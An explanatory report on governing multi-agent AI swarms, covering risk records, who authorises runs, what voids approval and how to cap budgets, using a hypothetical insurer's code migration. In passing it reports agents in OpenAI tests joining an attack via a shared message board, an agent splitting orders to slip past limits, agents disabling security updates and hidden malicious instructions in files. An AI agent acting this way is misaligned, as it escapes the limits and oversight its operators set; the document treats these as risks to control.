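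Each stage can miss problems. To allow for the difference between simulation and reality, the report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for less realistic simulations. It gives no values for this factor, so choosing one is a matter of judgement. In a pilot, close supervision can hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less closely. Even small changes, such as rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool, effectively create a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

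Like Sumner with the Bun port, the insurer could first try a small part of the job, with ten agents working on one module in a sandbox. It could then increase the number of agents and the size of the module separately. If it increased both at once, it would not know which had caused a new problem.

### Three tiers of shared governance

The Gradient Institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that deal with agents from other organisations. It divides deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

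Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in a company's internal system for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on common rules. In open environments, agents operate on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. An organisation can change or halt everything by itself under singular governance, but it depends on others' cooperation under federated governance, and more so in open environments.

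The hypothetical insurer's migration belongs in the singular tier because the insurer configures and deploys all 200 agents. It would leave that tier if, for example, an agent could open a support request with a software supplier and the supplier's agent answered, because the insurer could then no longer inspect or stop everything that influenced its run. An assessor should therefore base the tier on what the agents can reach as well as on the written plan.

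### The six agencies' advice

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), government security agencies recommend a narrower use of agents than many organisations would like. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

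The guidance divides the risks into five classes. Privilege risks come from giving agents more access than they need. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only once at the start. Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, for example by disabling security updates to keep a server running. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. Accountability risks arise when an organisation cannot trace why something happened. This list complements the six failure modes in the Gradient Institute's first report, which covers attackers much less. An assessor who used only the failure modes could overlook a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agents read.

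The agencies' general advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but some already use it for more than that. The same document notes that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes organisations using them to answer customers and to write code for software in live use. These are general observations, not survey results, so they do not show how common such uses are. However, the Bun port, which rewrote a widely used program, is hard to call low-risk.

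Taken literally, the advice would probably rule out the insurer's migration, since claims software affects whether people receive money they are owed. But the guidance does not define "low-risk", and it also recommends safeguards for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond the advice. The insurer can bring the run much closer to what the agencies have in mind by having the agents work with made-up claims on a separate branch of the code and having people test the result before it goes into service. If the insurer cannot separate the run from its live systems in this way, it should follow the advice and not use a swarm.

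### The arithmetic of scale

A simple formula gives the risk for a whole swarm. Suppose each agent has a probability p of committing at least one serious act outside its limits during a run. If the agents behave independently, the probability that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.1%, this gives about 18% for 200 agents and about 70% for 1,200 agents, roughly the number that found the message board in OpenAI's tests. The count should include every agent the run starts, even those that only replace finished ones.

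The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. For 200 agents, the probability falls to about 2% if p is 0.01% and rises to about 87% if p is 1%. A small pilot cannot determine which rate is right, because a run with 20 agents would have only a 2% chance of revealing a fault that affects one agent in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 agents to complete a run without any such act.

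Using fewer agents for longer does not necessarily reduce the risk, because each agent has more opportunities to do something wrong. The advantage of running 20 agents for 20 days is that people have more time to notice problems and intervene.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which derives related formulas for groups of agents, explicitly assumes that errors are independent. This assumption fails when agents share a model. In an extreme case, each agent's 0.1% chance of misbehaving comes entirely from a rare input that all 200 agents receive together. The chance of an incident is then only 0.1% per run, but an incident involves all 200 agents. The average is still 0.2 misbehaving agents per run, the same as with independent errors. With p unchanged, a shared weakness therefore makes incidents rarer but much larger, and agents meant to catch the error may fail at the same time.

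Communication can also change p. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, so a rate measured on isolated agents would have predicted their behaviour poorly. If contact between the insurer's agents raised p from 0.1% to 1%, the 18% figure would be far too low.

The calculation is therefore more useful as a warning against planning for zero incidents than as a forecast. The insurer should prepare both for one agent breaking its limits and for many doing so together.

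### The insurer's risk record

The assessment should result in a short document that the authoriser can read before deciding and that an investigator can consult afterwards. The hypothetical insurer's record might look like this, with all details invented:

| Entry | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Migrate the claims software over one weekend, using 200 agents for 48 hours |
| Need for a swarm | Agents can convert most files separately. The insurer rejected 20 agents over 20 days because its developers would have had to stop changing the code for that time |
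| Governance tier | Singular, provided that the agents cannot contact other organisations' agents |
| Data touched | Low, provided that the test database contains only made-up claims |
| Reversibility | Low risk, provided that the agents write only to a separate branch and cannot reach the backup |
| Outside reach | Low, provided that the agents have no email or internet access |
| Sub-agents | Medium. The orchestrator may start agents, up to a total of 200 |
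| Shared channels | High. All the agents use the same repository and test database |
| Most likely failures | Agents adopt incompatible data formats, or reviewing agents miss errors because they run on the same model as the writers |
| Tests so far | Ten agents migrated one small module in a sandbox without any serious act outside their limits. This is too few to detect rare failures |
| Effect of scale | About 18% chance of at least one serious act outside the limits, if the rate is 0.1% per agent and the agents are independent. The true rate is unknown |
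| Overall rating | Medium: low for data, reversibility and outside reach, raised one level for shared channels |

Each "low" rating depends on a condition. The security team should check these conditions before the record goes to the authoriser, because the requester may not know how the network is set up. If a condition turns out to be false, even on launch day, the overall rating no longer holds and the insurer has to assess the run again.

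## Who authorises a deployment

Some risk will remain at launch however carefully it has been recorded, and somebody has to accept it on the organisation's behalf. Authorisation should have five steps: a request, an independent review, a decision by a named person, a written record and an expiry date. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, found in 2026 that some firms had started using AI tools before they had clear governance arrangements. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, these firms had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions when risks emerged, and the governance they added later left gaps in accountability.

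### From request to expiry

The requester submits the risk record and the exact configuration she wants to run. The configuration includes the model and its version, the tools, the permissions, the maximum number of agents, any safeguards that will be off, and the start and end times. The authoriser can only approve what the request describes, and a request as vague as "use AI agents for the claims migration" would cover almost anything the agents later did.

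A reviewer then looks for reasons not to go ahead with the run. At the hypothetical insurer, the security team helped write the risk record, so it should not also be the reviewer. An engineer from another department could repeat some of the pilot tests, ask how the security team checked each condition, and look for real claims in the test database. The requester should not choose the reviewer, because she would prefer someone sympathetic to the project.

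The authoriser reads the record and the review, then approves the run, with or without conditions, or refuses it. A committee may advise, but one person should decide, so that someone can be questioned about the decision later. The authoriser also needs sufficient authority of her own. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. By the same reasoning, a manager who is not allowed to see medical records should not authorise 200 agents to read them.

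The written record should contain the decision, the reasons, the conditions and any of the reviewer's objections that the authoriser overruled. She should complete it before launch, because people who write down their reasons after an incident already know what went wrong. An investigator will want to know what she had seen when she decided. OpenAI has not disclosed this information for the restart of its tests on 7 July.

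Finally, the authorisation needs an end date, or it will gradually become permission for runs that nobody assessed. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each payroll cycle, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential for that cycle only, so the director has to make a new decision every month. The credential lists the employee records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer.

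The hypothetical insurer needs two expiry dates. Permission to run ends 48 hours after launch. Permission to launch might end two weeks after approval, because the code, the network and the staff on duty may have changed by then.

### The precedent of algorithmic trading

Financial firms faced a similar problem when they began letting software trade without a person approving each order. On 1 August 2012, a faulty deployment at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

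The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the cause in an order of October 2013. Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that routed customers' orders, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before. The new code reused a setting that had once activated this function, so orders that reached the eighth server activated it again. Knight had no written procedures for deploying code to this system and did not require a second technician to check the installation. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made the problem worse.

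A senior manager's approval probably would not have saved Knight, because the manager would have signed off the new code without knowing that one server lacked it. The case better supports checking, just before launch, that what is about to run matches what the authoriser approved. At the insurer, someone other than the person who configured the agents should compare the model version, tools and permissions on the machines with those in the request.

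Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has required a person designated by a firm's senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Each year, the risk function must write a validation report, which senior management must approve.

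The regulation lets senior management choose who authorises a deployment. It requires firms to separate their trading desks from risk control and compliance, but does not expressly specify which side the authoriser must come from. An organisation that copies the rule for agents should also require the authoriser to have no stake in the deployment's result.

The precedent is also weaker on testing because a swarm, unlike a conventional trading algorithm that follows written code, may take steps that nobody anticipated. The regulation's rules on who decides and what to record apply to agents much more easily than its methods for showing that an algorithm is safe.

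### Three ways to assign the decision

An organisation can leave the decision to the line manager of the team that wants the run, give it to a central committee, or approve whole classes of run in advance. If it uses a committee, the chair can be the named person who decides.

| Design | Speed | Knowledge of the task | Independence from those who want the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Usually the same day | High | Low |
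| Central committee | Days or weeks | Moderate, and dependent on what the requester writes | High, if members have no stake in the run |
| Pre-approved class | Immediate | High for the class, but nobody examines the particular run | High when the committee defines the class, low when the operator decides that a run fits it |

The authoriser has to come from outside the requester's entire reporting line. The line manager is the quickest person to ask and the most likely to notice a technical mistake in the plan, but she often wants the result as much as the requester does. If the insurer's head of claims software reports to a manager who has promised the board a finished migration, both of them have an incentive to believe that the risks are small.

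Members of a central committee have less reason to favour a particular run. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports the FCA's example of a firm whose independent ethics panel reviews proposed uses before deployment. A committee also sees requests from several departments, so it may notice that two swarms will write to the same database on the same weekend. Its main weakness is delay, because some people will stop asking for permission if they have to wait three weeks to do a day's work.

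Pre-approval avoids the delay for routine work. Dayos, an automation company that supplied another of IMDA's case studies, uses it for its own IT helpdesk, where an agent reads every request. The company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent takes no part in resolving the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

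Dayos could set broad limits for its largest class because every action in it is small and reversible. The actions of a swarm that rewrites a claims system would not be small, so a class for swarms would need narrower limits, such as one model version, a fixed list of tools, no access to customer data and no more than 20 agents.

Classes also encourage people to tailor their runs to fit a particular class. A manager could divide a run of 200 agents into ten runs of 20, much as the purchasing agent in Reid and colleagues' example split its orders. The organisation should therefore count related runs together, and someone other than the requester should check a sample of the classifications.

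A large organisation will probably want all three designs. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels according to factors such as what they may do, which data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a light procedure, those at the middle levels through an established impact assessment, and those at the higher levels through specialist review and, where appropriate, further testing. IMDA's case study shows that the arrangement is workable but not how well it works, because it does not report how long each procedure takes or how many agents each has stopped.

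### Responsibility inside and outside the organisation

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the first version of the IMDA framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. Its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

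The framework suggests dividing responsibility within an organisation among four groups. Leaders, such as board members and department heads, decide what the organisation may use agents for, which data the agents may reach and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set the minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users complete training, follow the rules and report faults.

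Outside the organisation, IMDA describes a chain from the model developer, through the suppliers of platforms, tools and finished systems, to the deployer and its users. The deployer stays accountable for what its agents do, so it needs enough information and control from its suppliers. IMDA recommends that deployers use contracts to set obligations on security, performance and data protection, and ask for features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it uses. If a supplier cannot provide them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own or give the agents less access.

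The hypothetical insurer's authoriser should therefore see the relevant terms of the supply contract. If the contract lets the developer replace the model at short notice, for example, the insurer could test one version on Thursday and run another on Saturday.

The framework is less specific about authorisation. Its chapter on accountability covers what an organisation should do after giving a deployment the "green light". Before then, the organisation should decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but the framework does not specify who should make that decision. Under the framework, leaders set general limits, but someone must still judge whether running 200 agents on a particular weekend falls within them.

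The case study from the accountancy firm PwC Singapore has a similar gap. It does not describe a separate authoriser, although PwC's wider governance rules may provide one. PwC uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and this person remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal AI team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Combining the roles of owner and authoriser is reasonable when a person reads every draft, but it would be much riskier at the insurer, where nobody can read everything the agents write.

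IMDA also recommends a central system that issues and tracks the identity of every agent, so that agents do not multiply unnoticed. The system should tie each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. An agent or a department is not enough for authorisation, because neither can explain a decision. The insurer's register should link all 200 agents to the run, and the run to the names of its accountable owner and its authoriser.

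### What the FCA expects

The UK's FCA has not gone as far as Singapore on registration. Its *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It creates no new rules, and so no new duty to register agents or their owners.

In practice, a firm would find it hard to meet the FCA's expectations without some kind of register. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map their use of AI and be ready to explain who oversees the models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the guidance also applies to AI that a supplier has embedded in another system. A register that listed only the agents a firm had built itself would therefore be incomplete.

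According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplies the system. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories on a framework that covers agents' identity and delegated authority, so more detailed expectations may follow.

The invented insurer would go further than most firms surveyed by the FCA and the Bank of England. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The figures cover only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

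### The chain at a frontier laboratory

Companies that develop the most capable models have their own authorisation chains. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to deploy the model and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

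The board's power to reverse a decision matters because everybody below the board works for the company that would profit from the release. The chief executive appoints or manages most of the people who advise him, and their recommendation does not bind him. The board can step in only if someone tells it about a disputed decision in time.

The procedure also focuses on new models and major changes in how OpenAI deploys them. It is unclear whether it played any part in approving the hacking tests of July 2026. A company can have a detailed procedure for releasing a model and still leave decisions about individual runs to whoever is on duty.

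Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee, so the auditor would be the more significant addition there. An external auditor could check whether the people who approved a deployment had followed the company's own procedure.

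The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not apply to deployers such as the insurer. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head what he called a "Super Intelligence Force". A published audit of how one company approved one deployment would be much better evidence than Clayton's appointment that the accord had changed anything.

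### Matching the authoriser to the risk

An organisation can set out in advance who decides at each level of risk. The following table gives an example for a fictional insurer with fictional staff. It uses the same ratings as the risk record.

| Overall rating | Example | Authoriser | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Twenty agents search public documents separately | The named owner of a pre-approved class. The operator registers each run | Six months for the class |
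| Medium | The insurer's migration, with made-up claims and a separate branch of the code | The head of operational risk, who is outside the requester's reporting line | One run, to start within two weeks |
| High | The same migration, with customers' names and addresses in the test database | The chief risk officer, with advice from a central committee | One run, to start within one week |
| Very high | The same migration, with medical records in the test database | The chief executive, after review by the board's risk committee. The normal answer is no | One run, to start within one week |

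The insurer's run is rated medium, so the head of operational risk decides whether to authorise it. She has no stake in whether the migration finishes by Monday, but she knows less about the software than the head of claims software. She therefore depends heavily on the independent engineer's review.

A careful authoriser would probably send the request back at least once. For example, the risk record allows "a total of 200" agents but leaves unclear whether the orchestrator may replace agents that finish or fail. If it replaced each agent twice, the run would use 600 agents. At the assumed rate of 0.1% per agent, the chance of at least one serious act outside the limits would rise from about 18% to about 45%. The head of operational risk should either limit the run to 200 agents, including replacements, or ask for a new assessment.

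Her conditions could include a final check by the security team on Friday afternoon that the agents cannot send email and that the test database contains only made-up claims. She should also explain in the record why the insurer is going beyond the six security agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. If the team then finds medical records in the database, the rating rises from medium to very high, and she no longer has authority to approve the run.

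Few swarms can be pre-approved if this table is applied strictly, because agents that exchange work through shared channels always start at medium. That is sensible for a first run. If the insurer later migrates ten similar systems the same way, a committee could reasonably create a pre-approved class for them, with the limits that worked the first time.

### What voids an authorisation

Some changes should end an authorisation before its expiry date, because they make the assessment behind it out of date. The record should list at least five:

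- A new model. The pilot tested the old one. Because a supplier may update a model without changing its name, the record should give the exact version.
- A new tool. An agent that gains a web browser can reach places that the assessment had ruled out.
- More agents. The risk calculation used the original number.
- A disabled safeguard. The authoriser accepted the risk on the assumption that the safeguard would be on.
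- An incident. This should include near misses and unapproved contact between agents, since either may show that the assessment missed something.

If one of these happens during a run, the operator should pause the run without having to judge whether the change is important. The authoriser or a deputy with the same authority therefore has to be available all weekend. If neither answers, the run stays paused.

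IMDA recommends a wider set of triggers for review that also includes changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for small changes, such as refining an agent's instructions, and a full one for changes such as a new model. Reid and colleagues' warning about reworded instructions supports a stricter rule. Their caution is justified for a swarm, because the same new sentence may reach 200 agents at once. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the small pilot after any change to the instructions and return to the authoriser if the results differ.

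An organisation can also plan for changes by authorising them one at a time. GovTech, the Singapore agency that develops digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, only on lower-risk systems and without connecting them to additional tools through external servers. GovTech tested controls for those connections before it started to extend the agents to other agencies and, later, to contractors. Each extension was a separate decision, which staff could base on what had gone wrong so far.

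### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a manager has to approve a similar run every week. She reads the first record closely and asks for changes. By the twentieth, she may check only that the form is complete, because the previous 19 runs caused no trouble. IMDA calls the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably "automation bias". The clean record justifies some confidence, but less than it seems to. If one run in 50 causes serious harm, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs in a row will cause none.

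Requesters also learn which answers lead to questions, and they copy the wording of forms that passed. The records then become more uniform and less informative while the authoriser is reading them less carefully.

The FCA warns firms against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, but auditors need a way to recognise when this is happening. IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, how long they take, and whether anyone's decisions differ greatly from those of colleagues. It intends these measures for approvals of single actions, but they also work for approvals of runs. For example, if one request in ten needed a change, a careful authoriser would have only about a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row unchanged.

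Such a streak can still be innocent, because reviewers may have persuaded requesters to withdraw weak proposals before they reached the authoriser. Staff who know that the auditor counts rejections can also produce a few by objecting to trivial details. The auditor should therefore check the documents too. Signs that approval is a formality include approvals dated after the first agent started, identical reasons for different runs, renewals without a new review, and conditions that nobody checked. The auditor can also ask the authoriser to describe the main risk of a recent run without looking at the file.

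The most direct test is for the auditor, with senior management's consent, to submit a request with a deliberate flaw. At the hypothetical insurer, the auditor might write on the form that the test database contains only made-up claims, but attach a document describing a nightly copy from the live system. Anyone who approves the request has either not read the attachment or not understood it.

Adding more approvals can make the problem worse. Each time an authorisation expires or is voided, the same few people receive another request and have less time for each one. Pre-approved classes help because they remove routine runs from the queue. An organisation whose authorisers approve everything should reduce the number of requests before adding a second signatory, who may assume that the first one read the record.

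## Who owns the budget of a run

An authorisation has to state the run's budget, which is the maximum money, tokens, time, agents and outside actions the run may use. Someone has to choose these limits, check usage against them during the run and explain that usage afterwards.

### Why a monthly budget is not enough

Companies usually budget by department, for a month or a year. Fortune (2026) cites reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after a leaderboard had ranked teams by their total use. An annual total could not show which jobs had been worth paying for, and Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising use with more useful features for customers.

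Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Such a cap curbs individual use but suits swarms poorly. The hypothetical insurer's migration should cost about $5,400, more than three months of that allowance, so the operator would be tempted to spread the run across colleagues' accounts. A department's monthly budget, by contrast, is too large to control a single run. If the claims department had $60,000 a month, the run could cost ten times its estimate without reaching the limit, leaving other teams little for the rest of the month.

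A monthly bill also arrives too late. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a report from late 2025 about four research agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out when it received a bill for $47,000. The story is second-hand, but if the agents spent at an even rate, a $5,400 cap on the run would have stopped them on the second day. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, and warns that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The catalogue doesn't show how common overruns are, because it leaves out runs that stayed within budget.

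The department still needs its monthly budget, because many runs that each stay under their own caps can together cost more than it can afford.

### What to cap

A spending limit alone would miss some of the worst outcomes, because an agent can send a thousand emails for very little money. Ye and Tan propose separate limits on tokens, calls to other software, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and external costs, with work ending as soon as any one limit is reached. A swarm also needs limits on the number of agents and on the depth of delegation (how many times authority may pass from one agent to another).

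The insurer's budget might look like this, with all figures invented:

| Resource | Reason for a separate cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Limits the bill, including paid services other than the model | $7,500, of which $6,000 is available at launch |
| Tokens | Still works if somebody enters the wrong price | 1.7 billion |
| Time | Ends the run while staff are on duty | 48 hours |
| Agents | Limits how many agents hold the run's permissions | 200 at once, and 200 in total including replacements |
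| Depth of delegation | Prevents sub-agents from starting their own | One level below the orchestrator |
| Outside actions | A single email can do harm at almost no cost | None |

The hours that people have for reviewing the output are a further limit, and they may well run out before the money does.

### Estimating the bill

A simple formula gives the expected cost of the model:

cost = agents × steps per agent × tokens per step × price per token

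A step is one call to the model, which reads the work so far and writes its next action. Developers charge different prices for the text a model reads (input) and writes (output), so the insurer has to calculate the two costs separately. Suppose each of the 200 agents takes 300 steps, each step uses 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the developer charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

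- Input: 200 × 300 × 20,000 = 1.2 billion tokens, which cost $4,800.
- Output: 200 × 300 × 500 = 30 million tokens, which cost $600.

The total is $5,400, or $27 per agent and 9 cents per step. The real bill could be lower, because this total excludes the caching discounts that developers give when a model rereads text it has recently processed.

The bill could also be much higher. Over 48 hours, 300 steps is only about one step every ten minutes. If each agent took one step a minute for the whole weekend, it would take 2,880 steps and the total bill would be $51,840. A 48-hour limit therefore does little to control the cost.

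The estimate of $5,400 assumes 20,000 input tokens per step, which holds only if the agents regularly discard or summarise earlier material. The agents studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reread their entire history at every step. If the insurer's agents did the same, their own earlier output would raise the average input to about 75,000 tokens per step and the bill to about $18,500, even if they read no files.

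The insurer also cannot simply ask an expert or the model for a better estimate. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. The models' forecasts of their own token use were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

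Some of this variation cancels out in a swarm. If each agent's cost typically differed from the average by 50%, and the agents were independent, the total for 200 agents would typically differ from its expected value by only about 3.5%. The insurer can therefore set a fairly tight cap on the run while letting individual agents' costs vary more. But a broken test server that made every agent repeat its work would raise all 200 costs together.

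A trial is the best basis for the estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one trial run costing eleven cents predicted the spending on a new coding task with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. The insurer has already tried ten agents on one module and can use their bills. Adding 36% to $5,400 gives about $7,300, so the example sets the cap at $7,500. The percentage comes from small tasks, so it is only a starting point. The same study found that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, which means the requester can lower the bill by writing better instructions.

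In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. This is about $10 per session but $1,250 per agent, because each agent averaged about 125 sessions. The insurer's $27 per agent is plausible only if each agent has one modest job and stops when it is done.

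### When agents start other agents

The depth limit matters because the number of agents can multiply. If each of the insurer's 200 agents could start three sub-agents that each did the same amount of work, the run would contain 800 agents and cost $21,600. If each of those sub-agents could start three more, the calculation would be

200 × (1 + 3 + 9) × $27 = $70,200.

No agent in this example spends more than $27, so a cap on each agent would not catch the problem.

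The solution is to take each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's. An agent with $27 that gives $6 to each of three sub-agents has $9 left for its own work. The four together can spend only $27, and the run can spend only $5,400, however many levels it has. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for any tree of agents in which each parent's own spending plus its children's budgets fits within the parent's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no children. If they stay within their budgets, each parent and its children together stay within the parent's budget, and the same reasoning applies at every level up to the orchestrator. Retries draw on the same budget as the first attempt.

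A sub-agent with $6 may run out of money before it finishes, so an agent has to weigh whether delegating is worth it. It had no reason to do that when each new agent came with its own $27.

Lost messages can cause a run to overspend even when its budget is carefully divided. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a budget for two payments, divided equally between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so the software that controls the workers treats A as failed and gives its share to B, which spends it. A's original payment then goes through, and the run has made three payments when only two were authorised.

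Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat A's share as spent until there is proof that the payment did not happen, no matter how much time passes. They checked the method with formal models and small experiments in which they deliberately crashed the software, but not in commercial use. It works only if agents cannot make payments by any other route. The error would usually cost cents if it involved tokens, but it would be serious for an insurer whose agents could pay claims.

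### Who should own the budget

The budget's owner could be the requester, the accountable owner or the platform team, which manages the company's shared AI tools and accounts. Ye and Tan explain how agents should divide a budget but not which manager should own it, so the case for each depends mainly on incentives.

The requester understands the work and can reduce the cost of a run by describing the task well. But if someone else pays, she has little reason to stop a run that might still produce something useful. Uber's leaderboard made this problem worse by giving teams credit for higher usage.

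A platform team sees the bills for every run, can spot one that looks unusual, and is well placed to reduce prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Uber lowered its cost per token by improving caching, changing the default model and showing engineers what they were spending, but its chief technology officer did not say whether total use had gone up or down. Rogelberg also cites a Bain & Company brief reporting that token costs halved in a year while use grew by 450%, which implies that spending nearly tripled. A platform team can make each token cheaper without knowing whether the insurer's migration is worth another $1,000. If its managers judge it on total spending, it may also refuse runs that are worth the money.

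The accountable owner is the best default budget owner because she has to explain both the result and the bill. Overspending and poor results often occur together, since agents stuck in a loop waste money and may also be damaging the work. At the insurer, the accountable owner is the head of claims software, who also requested the run. The money should therefore come from her department, and she should not be able to raise the authorised maximum herself.

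The rules for changing a cap during the run should be in writing before launch. For the insurer they could be:

| Person or team | Powers during the run |
|---|---|
| Operator | May lower any cap or pause the run, but may not raise a cap |
| Accountable owner | May release the $1,500 held back at launch |
| Authoriser | May approve more than $7,500, more agents, deeper delegation or outside actions, after a new assessment |
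| Platform team | Enters the new figure after checking who approved it |

Increasing a run's budget needs the authoriser's approval, even if the company can easily afford it, because the extra money allows more steps and the assessment was based on a certain amount of activity. Agents should not be able to change a budget cap, because an orchestrator that can raise its own cap effectively has no spending limit.

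### Warnings, hard caps and unfinished work

A run needs both a warning threshold, which alerts a person, and a hard cap, which stops the run whether or not anyone responds. A warning sent overnight may go unread, and a hard cap without a warning leaves no time to prepare for the stop.

Ye and Tan suggest watching whichever resource is closest to its limit:

utilisation = the largest of (time used ÷ time allowed), (money used ÷ money allowed), and so on for each resource.

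Suppose that after 24 hours, halfway through the run, the insurer's agents have spent $4,800 of the $6,000 available at launch, a utilisation of 80%. Whether this is a problem depends on how much work they have done. If they have converted only half the files, the run will cost about $9,600 at this rate, well above the authorised maximum, and the accountable owner should decide now what to leave out. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method for forecasting an agent's remaining token use while it works. The method's average error was 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative in each comparison, but it covers agents that work one step after another, so its accuracy for a swarm is unclear.

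Spending can slightly exceed even a hard cap. Zhu and Wang point out that Ye and Tan's monitor checks the budget between actions, so one call can exceed it before anyone knows the price. With 200 agents each in the middle of a 9-cent step, the insurer would overspend by about $18. For expensive actions, the software should reserve the highest possible price before the action starts. Telling agents to stay within budget is not enough, because earlier research cited by Ye and Tan found that models often exceed tight limits given only in their instructions.

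When the cap stops the run, some files will be half converted. The insurer can limit the damage by having agents save each file once it passes its tests and discard anything incomplete. The old system stays in service on Monday because the agents worked on a separate branch. The accountable owner should keep a little of the $1,500 reserve so that the orchestrator can list which files are finished. If agents were changing a live database, an immediate stop could leave records inconsistent, so the cap should block new work but let the agents finish or undo the current change.

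The accountable owner then has to choose between completing the work by hand, requesting another run and abandoning the migration. That choice should depend on whether converting the remaining files is worth the additional cost, not on the money already spent.

She may also need money to find out what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their review of the July break-in used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. An investigation at the insurer would be much smaller, but it could still cost more than the run.

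### Epoch AI's caps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published unusually detailed figures for its own spending in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a test with 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. An agent can see how much of its budget is left and can start sub-agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the four other models solved none.

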